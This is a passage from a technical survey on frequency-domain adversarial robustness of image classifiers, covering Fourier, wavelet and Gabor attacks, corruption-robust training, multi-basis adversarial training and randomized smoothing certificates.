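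Recent studies of vision transformers still tend to use the Fourier transform, as *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) does. Newer wavelet attacks often have other targets. *VERITAS* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-made images, describes an attack that decomposes an image into wavelets, changes the coefficients and reconstructs the image. *T-MLA* presents an attack on neural image compressors that is designed to degrade the decompressed picture rather than change a label. The five wavelet families it tested gave nearly identical results, but the optimiser had the same input and output quality targets each time, so this does not show that the choice of wavelet is unimportant.

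The closest recent test on classifiers is an attack that Kouni and colleagues published in 2026. It uses Gabor functions, which are waves inside a window. Like wavelets, Gabor functions have a position, a frequency and an orientation, but their window stays the same size at every frequency, while a wavelet's window shrinks as its frequency rises.

Kouni and colleagues ran the attack on standard pre-trained classifiers and on defended ones from RobustBench, including convolutional networks and transformers. The attack was about as successful as AutoAttack on the network used to compute it. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, when they tested the perturbed images on other networks.

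| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

They attribute the better transfer to patterns localised in both space and frequency. But AutoAttack and Fourier PGD were limited in how much they could change each pixel, while the Gabor attack was confined to an ellipsoid of equal volume, which lets single pixels change by much more. Defended networks trained under a per-pixel limit would have had little exposure to such changes. A Euclidean attack on plain pixels, confined to a ball of the same volume, would show how much of the advantage comes from the shape of the constraint and how much from the Gabor functions.

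## Training classifiers to resist perturbations in several bases

Training a classifier on a perturbation usually protects it against that perturbation. The training may not protect it against perturbations at other frequencies or perturbations whose size is limited in another basis, and can even make it more vulnerable to them. Researchers have therefore tried training on more varied images, on random waves, and on attacks in two bases at once.

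### Noise, fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with simulated damage at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
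| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Motion blur | 80.8 | 77.2 | 80.5 | 84.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 on fog and 25 on reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this difference by the frequencies each corruption changes. Noise changes high frequencies a lot relative to their strength in photographs, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both push a network to rely on low frequencies, so its accuracy falls when those change. The heat maps of the same networks are consistent with this explanation.

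For each corruption, they also calculated the share of the change's energy at high frequencies. The higher this share, the more the two training methods tended to help. The filter defined "high" broadly, keeping the 71% of coefficients with at least three cycles in both directions, but it counted a wave with 16 cycles across the image and none down it as low. The pattern has exceptions. For example, neither method improved accuracy on motion blur, although blur removes fine detail.

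Adversarial training raises average accuracy but increases the error on some corruptions. Yin and colleagues also divide a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and average the ratios, scaled so that the ordinary network scores 100. Adversarial training scores 108, which is worse than ordinary training. The ordinary network rarely fails on bright or foggy images, so a few extra mistakes there greatly increase the ratio. On fog, adversarial training raises the error from 10% to 27%.

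AutoAugment scores 64 and lowers accuracy on only one of the 15 corruptions, pixelation. Its designers had tuned it for clean accuracy, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests both. The standard policy also includes histogram equalisation, which changes tone in a related way, so reduced contrast may have been partly familiar to the network. On 12 ImageNet corruptions, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, while training with Gaussian noise raised it to 57.4%. Gaussian noise again reduced accuracy on fog, from 57.2% to 47.4%.

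Training on varied corruptions helps most when some of them resemble the test corruption. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could reproduce except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, rose from 54.3% to 90.2% with a training set that included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

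In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari and colleagues repeated the fog and contrast tests using a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet classes. They included networks trained with a penalty that either steers the gradient towards low frequencies or spreads it over many frequencies. Accuracy is in per cent, at the second severity level.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast |
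|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 44.6 | 40.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8 | 35.0 | 27.1 |
| Adversarial | 81.8 | 13.7 | 18.5 |
| Gradient steered to low frequencies | 84.4 | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Gradient spread over frequencies | 88.5 | 59.7 | 53.0 |

The first three rows confirm the trade-off on larger images. The fourth row is evidence against the frequency explanation. A network with its gradient concentrated at low frequencies did about as well as the ordinary one on both corruptions, so a low-frequency preference is not enough to cause the losses. Noise training and adversarial training may cause them by teaching a network to ignore faint differences in brightness, since fog and low contrast make every difference faint. The apparent remedy in the last row depends on the strength of the penalty. Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy on fog to 40.5%.

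The opposite trade-off can also occur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their *FastDINOv2* transformers first on blurred images and then on full-size ones. These models made fewer errors than standard DINOv2 on brightness, contrast, fog and frost corruptions, but were more sensitive to high-frequency noise.

### Why matching fog's spectrum did not help

If low-frequency corruptions are the weak point, an obvious response is to add low-frequency noise in training. Yin and colleagues measured how much simulated fog changes each Fourier coefficient of CIFAR-10 images on average. They then trained a network on "fog noise", a sum of waves with independent random strengths:

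$$\delta=\sum_{u,v}a_{u,v}\,U_{u,v},\qquad a_{u,v}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{u,v}^2)$$

They chose each σ to match the typical size of fog's change at that frequency. Accuracy on real simulated fog then fell at every severity:

| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

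Even so, the network became more robust to single low-frequency waves.

A spectrum of this kind records the average size of the change at each frequency, but not its direction or how it depends on the picture. For example, halving contrast turns the row of pixels 10, 20, 30, 40 into 17.5, 22.5, 27.5, 32.5 and shrinks its slowest non-constant DCT coefficient from −22.3 to −11.2. In a lower-contrast row, the same coefficient might shrink from −4 to −2. This corruption always moves non-constant coefficients towards zero without changing their sign, so a row that brightens from left to right still does.

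Noise with a typical size of 11.2 at that frequency is as likely to strengthen the pattern as to weaken it, and it reverses the fainter row in about 36% of draws. A network trained on such noise learns that broad shading is unreliable, whereas broad shading in a picture with halved contrast is weaker but still a good guide.

Another reason, Yin and colleagues suggest, is that photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but it loses much more if it ignores low ones.

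Whether fog appears to be a low-frequency corruption also depends partly on how its spectrum is plotted. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses a logarithmic scale and finds changes at higher frequencies that are invisible in the original figure. These changes cannot explain the failed experiment, because fog noise matched the measured spectrum at all frequencies, but they are another reason to be careful with labels like "low-frequency".

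### Training on random waves

Other researchers add single waves to training images instead of noise with a fixed spectrum. Soklaski and colleagues did this within AugMix, which runs each image through three chains of one to three random operations, blends the results with random weights, and blends that mixture with the original. They gave AugMix a new operation that adds a Fourier wave with random frequency, direction, phase and strength. They drew the frequency uniformly, because choosing uniformly among all the waves would favour high frequencies.

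This table gives the error of their Wide ResNets in per cent, averaged over all corruptions and severities in the corrupted columns.

| Operations | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 53.6 |
| Waves | 6.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 46.4 |
| Rotations, shears and shifts | 5.6 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 42.0 |
| The same with waves | 5.9 | 11.6 | 27.5 | 38.6 |
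| Standard AugMix | 5.1 | 10.9 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| AugMix with four benchmark operations | 5.1 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 35.5 |
| AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 9.9 | 24.9 | 34.8 |

Waves reduced the error on corrupted images in every comparison and slightly raised it on clean ones. The benefit shrank as the other operations became more varied, from 9 percentage points to 1 on CIFAR-10. As a control, the sixth row adds brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness changes that overlap with the benchmark, and these helped less than waves did.

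The network trained with waves also resisted single waves at all frequencies, but it did worse than standard AugMix on the most severe contrast and impulse noise corruptions in CIFAR-100. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves in a frequency band reliably predicts robustness to corruptions made up mostly of those waves. The exceptions they report and the fog-noise result suggest that it does not.

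Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) gives the waves a separate path through training. In this method, which Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, introduced, each colour channel c receives its own wave A with a random frequency f and direction ω:

$$x'_c=\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c+\sigma_c\,A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big)$$

The strength σ follows an exponential distribution, so weak waves are common and very strong ones are rare. Training minimises the average of two losses, one on images with ordinary augmentation and one on images with waves.

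The separate path is for batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread over a batch of images. Waves shift these statistics, so Vaish and colleagues give the wave images their own set of normalisation layers and discard that set after training. They tested this on a ResNet-18 against sending only wave images through a single set. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 corrupted | ImageNet clean | ImageNet corrupted |
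|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waves | 94.2 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 32.9 |
| Waves, one set of layers | 92.4 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 58.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Waves, separate layers | 94.7 | 88.2 | 77.9 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 35.9 |

Separate layers recover nearly all of the lost clean accuracy. But the model in the third row also trains on images without waves and uses twice as much computation per step, so the layers may not be the only cause of the improvement.

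On ImageNet, the method raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 46.2%, and from 49.2% to 53.9% when combined with PRIME, another augmentation method. The gains were largest on noise. Some test corruptions, such as concentric sine waves and noise of a single frequency, closely resemble the training waves, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions.

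Vaish and colleagues draw their waves at random rather than searching for the model's weaknesses, although they call the resulting images adversarial. They compare AFA with AugMax, which searches for the most damaging mixture of operations. Both methods use AugMix for the ordinary images. On corrupted ImageNet images, a ResNet-18 scored 41.1% with AFA and 36.5% with AugMax, and on CIFAR-10 the two were within 1 point of each other. AugMax needs about eight times the computation of standard training, while AFA needs twice. All these tests used corruptions, so they don't show how well AFA would resist PGD.

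On the ImageNet scale where AlexNet's error counts as 100, AFA lowered a ResNet-50's score from 76.7 to 68.0. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) achieves about half that improvement, from 76.7 to 72.4, without any frequency-based augmentation. Its method replaces the filters that react most to corruption with altered copies of steadier ones. With modern training settings, including stronger augmentation, the same architecture scores 66.5 without the method and 61.5 with it. The paper does not combine AFA with those settings, so it is unclear how much AFA's random waves would still help.

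### Adversarial training in one frequency band

Random waves don't test a classifier's worst case. Maiya and colleagues both trained and tested networks with band-limited attacks. They divided the 64 block-DCT frequencies into four bands and trained one network on each. They then trained 64 networks per dataset, one for each frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency.

On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks were robust to attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected networks across a fairly broad range of frequencies, while training on low frequencies protected them across a narrower range.

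Some of this transfer may occur because the sign step leaks energy into frequencies outside the training band, so the network also trains on those frequencies. In a row of eight pixels, 18% of the energy leaks for both the lowest-frequency non-constant cosine and the highest-frequency one, so the leak doesn't explain why high-frequency training transfers more widely.

Training also protected against low-frequency waves in the fog-noise experiment. Only Yin and colleagues tested whether such protection extends to a corruption with a similar spectrum, and they found that it did not.

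Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It classified 92.0% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% under PGD, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained network. They suggest that this result explains why low-frequency augmentation failed in earlier work. But removing high frequencies does not train a network to resist perturbations at the low frequencies that remain, so the fog-noise result needs a separate explanation.

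Huang and colleagues also propose a training penalty on the difference between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 50.0% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 80.0%. The transform applies to the outputs, so its frequencies are not those of the image. The gain may come simply from keeping the two outputs close.

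Training need not treat all frequencies equally. Maiya and colleagues took one attack step from the low-frequency half of the gradient and one from the high-frequency half, and weighted them by λ and 1 − λ:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\operatorname{sign}(g_{\text{high}})$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy, though on ImageNet robustness dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose, then fell sharply, because networks trained on that dataset rely more on high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues conclude that a network needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most for its data.

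Newer evidence supports this dependence on the dataset. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, attacks on an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier did.

### Six attacks in two bases

Band-limited training still measures every perturbation in pixels. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 against limits in two bases. For both pixels and DCT coefficients, they limited the largest change, the Euclidean length and the sum of absolute changes, which gives six attacks. Let L_i be the average loss under attack i. The aim is to make the worst of the six as small as possible:

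$$\min_\theta\ \max_{i=1,\dots,6}L_i(\theta)$$

The algorithm gives each attack a weight w_i, starting at 1. For each batch of training images, it picks one attack at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and takes an adversarial training step against it. After every five passes through the CIFAR-10 data, it measures all six losses on separate validation images and updates the weights:

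$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta L_i(\theta)}$$

Suppose two attacks have losses of 1 and 2, and η is 0.5. After one update the weights are 1.65 and 2.72, so the second attack gets 62% of the batches. If the losses stay the same, it gets 73% after the next update. The attack with the highest loss keeps gaining weight until its loss falls.

After 40 rounds, the algorithm averages the weights of the last three networks. In theory, it should average the outputs of the networks from every round. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues prove that this combined classifier comes within a chosen margin of the best possible worst-case loss. The required number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of attacks. However, the proof assumes that training nearly minimises the weighted loss in each round, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. In a test with the last three networks, averaging weights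 and averaging outputs gave union accuracies of 36.2% and 37.8%, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which method.

Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under all six attacks. It can't exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack. The table compares the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with two simpler rules. Round robin trains on each attack in turn, and greedy always trains on the attack against which the classifier has the worst validation result. Figures are percentages.

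| Test | Round robin | Greedy | Multiplied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.8 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| Largest change, pixels | 30.0 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| Largest change, DCT | 45.6 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| Sum of changes, pixels | 53.5 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| Sum of changes, DCT | 41.4 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Union of all six attacks | 29.7 | 32.0 | 36.2 |

The network trained only on pixel attacks kept 44.0% accuracy under the pixel limit, and the one trained only on DCT attacks kept 51.9% under the DCT limit, but each did far worse in the other basis. The network trained on both attacks scored 5 and 10 points lower on these two tests, but had no comparable weakness in either basis.

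Most of the algorithm's gain over greedy seems to come from averaging its last three networks. Without averaging, its union accuracy was 33.2%, with a spread of 6 points between runs, compared with 32.0% and a spread of 4.6 points for greedy. The published versions of the two simpler rules do not appear to use averaging. A fair test would average their last networks too.

Round robin also wastes part of its training by using a third of its batches for the two Euclidean attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the absolute changes in a perturbation within the Euclidean limit of 0.1 sum to at most 5.5, which is below the sum attacks' limit of 7.84. The sum attacks can therefore use every perturbation in the Euclidean tests, and a classifier that withstands the sum attacks also withstands the Euclidean ones.

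The extra training time is modest because each batch faces only one attack:

| Dataset | Pixel attack only | DCT attack only | Round robin | Greedy | Multiplied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hours | 2.25 | 2.09 | 3.36 | 2.67 | 2.90 |
| CIFAR-10, hours | 7.66 | 7.06 | 10.61 | 8.70 | 9.51 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the full algorithm takes 24% longer than training on the pixel attack alone, partly because the sum attacks use 20 steps in training instead of 10.

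### Checking the results with the Euclidean tests

The two redundant tests are useful for another purpose. A Euclidean limit allows the same perturbations in pixels and in orthonormal DCT coefficients, so a classifier should have the same robust accuracy in both. A gap means that at least one attack is not working as well as it could. These are the Euclidean results in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, DCT | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, DCT |
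|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 71.9 | 72.0 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| Greedy | 69.0 | 69.0 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Multiplied weights, last network | 69.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 84.6 |
| Multiplied weights, three averaged | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 84.5 |

The CIFAR-10 columns agree, but on MNIST the DCT attack does less damage in every row, and the gap reaches 13 points for the most robust networks.

One possible cause is that the DCT attack clips late, which could remove much of a perturbation on MNIST's mostly black images. The pixel attack may avoid this loss by clipping during its search, as PGD often does. The Euclidean limit is also ten times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so clipping can remove more.

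The searches may also have got stuck at different local optima. The reported figures come from a single run of the attack per image. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues say that 20 random restarts led to the same overall conclusions, but the gap could still have shrunk. Variation between training runs is a weaker explanation, because both attacks tested the same networks. That variation is 8 to 19 points for round robin and greedy, but only 3 to 4 points for the other networks. An error in scaling the DCT would also produce a gap, but that gap should appear on CIFAR-10 too.

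The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these causes. Running both attacks from the same starting points, with the same clipping at every step, would separate the effect of clipping from the other causes. The other DCT results on MNIST may also be too high, since they use the same late clipping. The agreement on CIFAR-10 suggests that the transform itself is not at fault, but it only covers perturbations of length 0.1. The limit on the largest change to any DCT coefficient allows lengths of up to 3.3, where clipping could matter much more.

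### Multi-attack training in 2025 and 2026

In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of picking one attack at a time, training against 21 attacks. Three have limits on pixel norms, one uses a model of human perception, and the other 17 include fog, JPEG and Gabor attacks. The algorithm favours attacks whose loss has recently been falling, attacks that seem to reduce the loss under others, and attacks it has rarely used.

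The 2020 algorithm repeatedly multiplies the weight of the worst attack, so it trains more and more on an attack that the network makes no progress against. This suits someone who needs a guarantee about robustness to the worst attack. The newer algorithm tends to shift to other attacks in that situation, which suits someone who wants good average robustness.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also measured how training against one attack changes accuracy under the others. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust to perturbations with a limit on the largest pixel change, and trained it against one attack for three epochs. Training against attacks bounded by pixel norms improved robustness to most of the other kinds, but training against most of the other kinds reduced robustness to attacks bounded by pixel norms. Across all the pairs they show, the changes in accuracy added up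 to a net loss.

Most current work on union accuracy combines several norms but uses only one basis. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports union accuracies of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, 2 to 3 percentage points above the better of two earlier methods. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on the statistics of the weights and improves union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both papers test perturbations limited by their largest change, Euclidean length or sum of absolute changes, all measured on pixel values.

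Their figures are hard to compare with those from 2020 because the tests omit the DCT attacks and the perturbation limits differ. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which also samples one attack per batch, uses typical CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for the largest change, 0.5 for the Euclidean length and 12 for the sum of absolute changes. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues allowed nearly twice the largest change, but only a fifth of the Euclidean length and about two thirds of the sum. Adding the three DCT attacks to a current union test would show whether networks trained on several pixel norms still have the weakness to DCT perturbations that pixel-trained networks had in 2020.

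## Certified robustness in a transform domain

Accuracy under six attacks is only an upper limit on a classifier's worst-case accuracy, and a lower limit requires a certificate. When the perturbation budget limits Euclidean length, a certificate for pixels also holds for orthonormal coefficients. Robustness is harder to certify when the budget limits the largest coefficient, because the usual conversion from a Euclidean certificate only covers very small perturbations.

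### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g returns the same label for every perturbation shorter than

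$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. If σ is 0.25 and f labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "cat" and 2.3% "dog", the certified radius is 0.125 × (2 + 2) = 0.5. If f labels only 80% of the copies "cat", the radius falls to 0.21.

The proof considers the classifier f that would lose its majority under the smallest perturbation. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For 97.7% of the noise to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be two standard deviations away, a distance of 0.5. Moving the image by less than 0.5 leaves more than half of the noise on the "cat" side. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The proof holds for any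 f, including networks of any size.

For a neural network, the vote shares must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to count its votes. They then replace p_A with a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, and p_B with one minus that bound. If 97,900 copies vote "cat", the bound is about 97.8% and the radius is still 0.50. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. Certifying one ImageNet picture with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds.

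More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. The table shows the best result at each radius on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy, % | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Accuracy on clean images, % | 67 | 57 | 57 | 44 |
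| σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A radius of 0.5 is small for an image of this size. A perturbation at that radius, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, changes each by a third of one grey level.

Newer systems often denoise the noisy copies before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model for this. The denoiser counts as part of f, so the guarantee also covers attacks adapted to the denoiser. Such attacks might defeat the wavelet-denoising defence of Pramanick and colleagues.

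### The same radius in every orthonormal basis

Let T be an orthonormal transform and ε the smoothing noise, which has variance σ² in every pixel value and no correlation between values. The covariance matrix of the transformed noise is

$$T(\sigma^2I)T^{\top}=\sigma^2TT^{\top}=\sigma^2I$$

The coefficients therefore receive the same kind of noise as the pixels. Adding noise to the coefficients and transforming back produces the same noisy images with the same probabilities, so the votes and the radius do not change. Since the perturbation's length also stays the same, a certified radius of 0.5 for pixels also holds for DCT, Haar or orthonormal Fourier coefficients.

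Clipping does no harm here. It moves the perturbed image closer to the original, so the image stays inside the certified ball.

The ball also includes band-limited perturbations and many sets of perturbations whose limits differ between coefficients. If coefficient k may change by at most ε_k, the certificate covers every allowed perturbation whenever the squares of these limits add up to less than R². For example, if an attacker may change only the 64 lowest-frequency DCT coefficients in each of three colour channels (192 in all), a radius of 0.5 covers changes of less than 0.5/√192, or about 0.036, in each coefficient.

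A transform can also be part of the certified network. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes a classifier with a layer that computes an orthonormal DCT, removes the high frequencies and transforms back. This layer cannot lengthen a perturbation, so it is easy to include in a bound on how fast the scores can change. According to the paper, the layer removes high frequencies because attackers hide perturbations there. The band-limited attacks of Maiya and colleagues support this for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but not for ImageNet ones.

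### A limit on the largest coefficient

Dividing a Euclidean radius by √n, which is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, converts it directly to a limit on the change in each coefficient. A radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees stability only when every coefficient changes by less than 0.0090.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues reduce the divisor by making the classifier ignore part of its input. It first projects the coefficients onto a low-dimensional subspace, using a projection matrix Π, and classifies what remains. Projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once, so the perturbations δ and Πδ have the same effect on the label. Only the length of Πδ matters. Its greatest possible value, when no coefficient changes by more than 1, is the projection's infinity-to-2 operator norm:

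$$\|\Pi\|_{\infty\to2}=\max_{\|z\|_\infty\le1}\|\Pi z\|_2$$

A classifier with Euclidean radius R therefore keeps its label as long as no coefficient changes by as much as R/‖Π‖∞→2.

For a subspace of dimension r, this norm lies between √r and √n. Four coefficients are enough to show both extremes:

| Subspace | Dimension | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| All four coefficients | 4 | 2 |
| The first two coefficients | 2 | 1.41 |
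| The first coefficient | 1 | 1 |
| Equal changes to all four | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, changing every coefficient by 1 gives a perturbation of length 2 that lies in the subspace, so the projection removes none of it. A low dimension helps only if the subspace also involves few coefficients.

The method suits the DCT better than pixels. A classifier of photographs needs a subspace that keeps overall brightness. In pixels, a change in brightness changes every value equally, so the norm is √n and the projection gains nothing. In the DCT, brightness is a single coefficient per channel, and a few more describe most of the broad shading.

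Awasthi, Jain and colleagues used sparse principal component analysis to look for a suitable subspace. This method finds directions that describe much of the variation in the data but involve few coefficients. They kept 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel. On CIFAR-10, the norms were at most 17.45 for red, 17.51 for green and 17.39 for blue, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 30.22. The table shows what a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees.

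| Classifier's input | Divisor | Certified limit per DCT coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| All coefficients | 55.42 | 0.0090 |
| Projection for CIFAR-10 | 30.22 | 0.0165 |
| Projection for CIFAR-100 | 29.97 | 0.0167 |
| Any 200 DCT coefficients per channel | 24.49 | 0.0204 |

The last row gives the smallest divisor possible with 200 dimensions per channel. Keeping only the 200 lowest frequencies would achieve this divisor, but might lose more of the image than a subspace fitted to the data.

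The improvement is nearly twofold, but 0.0165 is far below the limit of 0.06 in the DCT attack of Awasthi, Yu and colleagues. Certifying 0.06 with this projection would require a Euclidean radius of 1.8.

Clipping needs more care with this certificate than with the Euclidean one. If every coefficient changes by 0.0165, the perturbation has a length of about 0.9, and its component in the subspace has a length of at most 0.5. Clipping can move part of the perturbation from outside the subspace into it and so invalidate the guarantee. The smaller limit of 0.0090 avoids this problem because it keeps the length of the whole perturbation below 0.5.

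### Bounding the operator norm

The projection's norm is hard to compute because the largest value occurs at a corner of the cube of allowed changes, where every entry of z is 1 or −1. The cube for one colour channel has 2¹⁰²⁴ corners, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. A certificate needs an upper bound on the norm, but searching only some of the corners gives a lower bound, because an unchecked corner may have a larger value.

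A relaxation gives an upper bound on the norm by maximizing over a larger set than the corners. The squared norm is the largest value of zᵀΠz over the corners z, and zᵀΠz equals the sum of the entries of Π multiplied by the corresponding entries of the matrix zzᵀ. The relaxation replaces zzᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix X (one for which vᵀXv is never negative) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. Every corner gives such a matrix, so the new maximum is at least the squared norm. Computers can find this maximum efficiently, and it is at most π/2 times the squared norm. Its square root therefore overestimates the norm by at most about 25%.

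The relaxation also yields a short proof that anyone can check. Find non-negative numbers y_i such that diag(y) − Π is positive semidefinite, where diag(y) is the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal. Then, for every z in the cube,

$$z^{\top}\Pi z\le\sum_i y_iz_i^2\le\sum_i y_i$$

For the projection onto the first two of four coefficients, y = (1, 1, 0, 0) works. Its entries sum to 2, so the norm is at most √2, which is also its exact value.

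General-purpose software for such problems is slow at this size. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm that keeps one weight per coefficient and raises the weights of coefficients whose constraint the current solution violates. Each round requires only the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled matrix and produces a valid upper bound, so stopping early can weaken the certificate but not invalidate it. On random positive semidefinite matrices with 4,500 rows, the algorithm took 519 seconds on average, a commercial solver took 5,580, and their results were within 0.5% of each other.

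### What the projection costs in accuracy

The subspaces have a reconstruction error of at most 0.0345, apparently as a share of the images' energy. Even 3% of a photograph's energy can include much of its detail, because fine-scale coefficients are small.

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as small. Their curves for Euclidean certificates show this loss at very small radii, where ordinary smoothing does better, but the projection helps at larger radii. When at least 35% of CIFAR-10 images had to be certified at a radius of 1.0, ordinary smoothing reached a clean accuracy of about 50%, and the projected classifier reached about 65%. These tests used a ResNet-32 and ordinary principal component analysis.

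The gain comes from removing noise. A 200-dimensional subspace keeps nearly all of the picture's energy but only a fifth of the noise energy. In the best setting, σ was 13% higher than in ordinary smoothing, but the noise that reached the network had only a quarter as much energy.

The projected classifiers also had higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against perturbations whose largest DCT coefficient is bounded. This improvement comes from both a larger Euclidean radius and a smaller divisor, so the operator norm does not account for all of it.

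Similar subspaces exist for sound. For speech recordings cut into frames of 1,200 values, the upper bounds on the norms of projections onto 200 dimensions in the DCT basis ranged from 21.3 to 24.4, compared with a norm of 34.6 without projection. The projections lost about 5% of the signal. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues did not train a certified speech classifier, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

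### Fourier waves and certified classifiers

A certificate covers only the surroundings of one image, so a classifier can have large certified radii on clean photographs but small ones on altered photographs. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* by making Fourier heat maps of three smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. Following Yin and colleagues, they added a wave of norm 4 to each colour channel, then certified the altered image. Each cell shows the average certified radius, counting wrong predictions as zero.

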